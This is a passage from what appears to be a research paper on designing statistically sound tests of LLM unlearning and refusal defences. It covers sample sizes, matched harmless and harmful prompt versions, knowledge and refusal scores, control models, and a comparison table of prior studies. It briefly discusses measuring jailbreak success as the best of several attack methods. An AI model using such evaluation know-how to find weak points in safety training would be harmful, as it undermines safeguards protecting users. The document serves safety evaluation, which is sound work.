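Differences between domains are easy to exaggerate when each domain has few questions. In their AIR-Bench test, Zhang and colleagues used 15 questions per category. Suppose that a model gives a harmful response to 3 of 15 questions, or 20%. The Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

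where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 7% to 45%. A category with one failure and a category with six could have the same true rate.

To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

Estimating a rate of 20% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes 246 questions. Matching this precision in each of the 16 AIR-Bench categories would take 3,936.

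Rewordings add less information than new questions. AdvExtent, for example, words each topic in three ways. If responses to the same topic have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ requests in groups of $m$ provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent requests. With a correlation of 0.5, AdvExtent's 417 requests are worth about 209.

Using the same requests before and after unlearning makes a comparison more precise. Suppose that out of 246 requests, 40 get a harmful response only before unlearning, 10 only after, and 20 both times. The rate of harmful responses falls by 12.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points. Two separate sets of 246 requests with the same rates would give a margin of 6.7 points.

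The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. If a defence has no effect in any of 20 domains, testing each domain at the 5% level will still produce one apparently significant change on average. Researchers should decide in advance which comparisons they will make, or correct for the number of comparisons.

### A design that separates the limits

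A test has to vary domain, unclear intent and complexity independently to separate their effects. It could start with four domains, only two of which are in the forget set. Each domain should have tasks at three levels of complexity: tasks that need one fact, tasks that need several linked facts, and tasks that come with a document containing the facts.

Every task appears in three versions that differ only in the stated purpose. One gives a harmless purpose, one gives none, and one makes a harmful purpose clear. For a question about what to mix with potassium nitrate, the harmless version could give tomato growing as the purpose, and the ambiguous version would give no purpose. Because the task is the same, a difference between the responses reflects the stated purpose and not the subject.

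Harmless versions of the test questions show whether a defence blocks legitimate use of the same knowledge. The test should also include nearby questions and unrelated ones. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* makes this distinction. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds "Boundary" questions to check what knowledge a model retains, and for jailbreaks it reports the highest accuracy any of several attack methods achieves. This is more informative than an average because an attacker can choose the method.

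Four domains and three levels of complexity make 12 groups. With 246 tasks per group and three versions of each task, the test needs 8,856 prompts. A smaller test with 60 tasks per group needs 2,160. At a rate of 20%, its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for a single group and 6 for a whole domain, so it would be better for comparing domains than for detecting a weakness in one group.

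*Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports several measures because no single score captures forgetting, robustness and retained ability. A test of safety also needs separate scores for the parts of a response:

| Score | What it measures | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Whether the response would help someone do harm | Grade each part of the request separately |
| Knowledge | Whether the model has the relevant facts | Ask related harmless questions in several formats |
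| Refusal | Whether the model declines all, some or none of the request | Label each response, with gibberish as its own category |
| Explanation | Whether it says what it withholds and gives a true reason | Have people check the reason |
| Safe help | How much permitted help it provides | Compare with a list written in advance |

Gibberish would get a low harm score here but would not count as a good refusal. The knowledge score, which should come from a separate conversation, helps to distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that refuses to give it. Jiang and colleagues tried to make the same distinction in SoSBench.

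The knowledge score also needs to be checked. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which evaluates unlearning in models that process both images and text, proposes that a sound measure should distinguish models that have the target knowledge from models that never learned it. In biology, the score could be tested on the unfiltered and filtered Deep Ignorance models. If it failed to separate them, it would be of little use for judging an unlearned model.

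### Controls and human checks

The design needs at least three comparison models. The base model shows how much the defence changed. A refusal-trained model, made with the same harmful requests and retain set, shows whether forgetting adds anything beyond ordinary safety training. A random-forgetting control shows how much of the effect comes from general damage, which could contribute because forgetting random tokens lowered the attack success rate in the Eraser experiments. This control should lose about as much general ability as the unlearned model, or the comparison will be unfair.

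Suppose that harmful content appears in 60% of the base model's responses, 25% of the refusal-trained model's, 40% of the random-forgetting control's and 10% of the unlearned model's. Unlearning lowered the rate by 50 percentage points. Refusal training would have lowered it by 35, and damage alone could account for 20 points of the reduction. These effects may overlap, so they should not be added. If the unlearned model also answers the knowledge questions as well as the base model, its advantage probably comes from suppressing the knowledge.

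People should label a random sample of responses from every model and every group of requests, without knowing which model produced them. Estimating a false positive rate of about 5% to within 3 points takes roughly 200 responses labelled harmless. The sample should include many partial answers, since graders struggle most with responses that are neither plain refusals nor full compliance. For ambiguous requests, the labellers need a written policy, because they may agree on what a response contains and still disagree on whether it is acceptable.

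### What the existing studies tested

The table compares this design with the main tests of six systems. "Part" means that the test was small or indirect, or that the study gave only examples or combined this score with another. The RMU column combines the WMDP and SoSBench studies.

| Part of the design | Eraser | CKU | Safe Unlearning | RMU | Deep Ignorance | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
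| Several domains | No | No | Part | Yes | No | Part |
| Ambiguous intent | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes |
| Complex requests | No | No | No | No | Part | No |
| Matched harmless requests | Yes | No | Yes | Part | No | Part |
| Harmful content | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowledge | Part | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusal | Part | Part | Part | No | No | Part |
| Explanation | Part | No | Part | No | No | Part |
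| Safe help | Part | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Base model | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusal-trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random-forgetting control | Yes | No | No | No | – | – |

The dashes mark systems that don't use unlearning. The table records what researchers tested, not how well each system did. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, warns that studies are hard to compare directly because there is no common evaluation standard.

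CKU's comparison with randomly chosen weights does not count as a random-forgetting control, because that version was still trained on harmful answers. Safe Unlearning's entry for the base model is "Part" because its main comparison used a copy that had already been trained on harmless dialogues. Deep Ignorance has "Part" for complex requests because it tested supplied documents but not planning or long chains of reasoning.

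None of these studies varied domain, intent and complexity together, and none scored explanations separately. CKU has the most gaps, including every row that would test the limits Shi and colleagues state. A first test could compare CKU with its base model and a refusal-trained model on the 2,160-prompt version of the design, which would require grading 6,480 responses. Adding a random-forgetting control would bring the total to 8,640.
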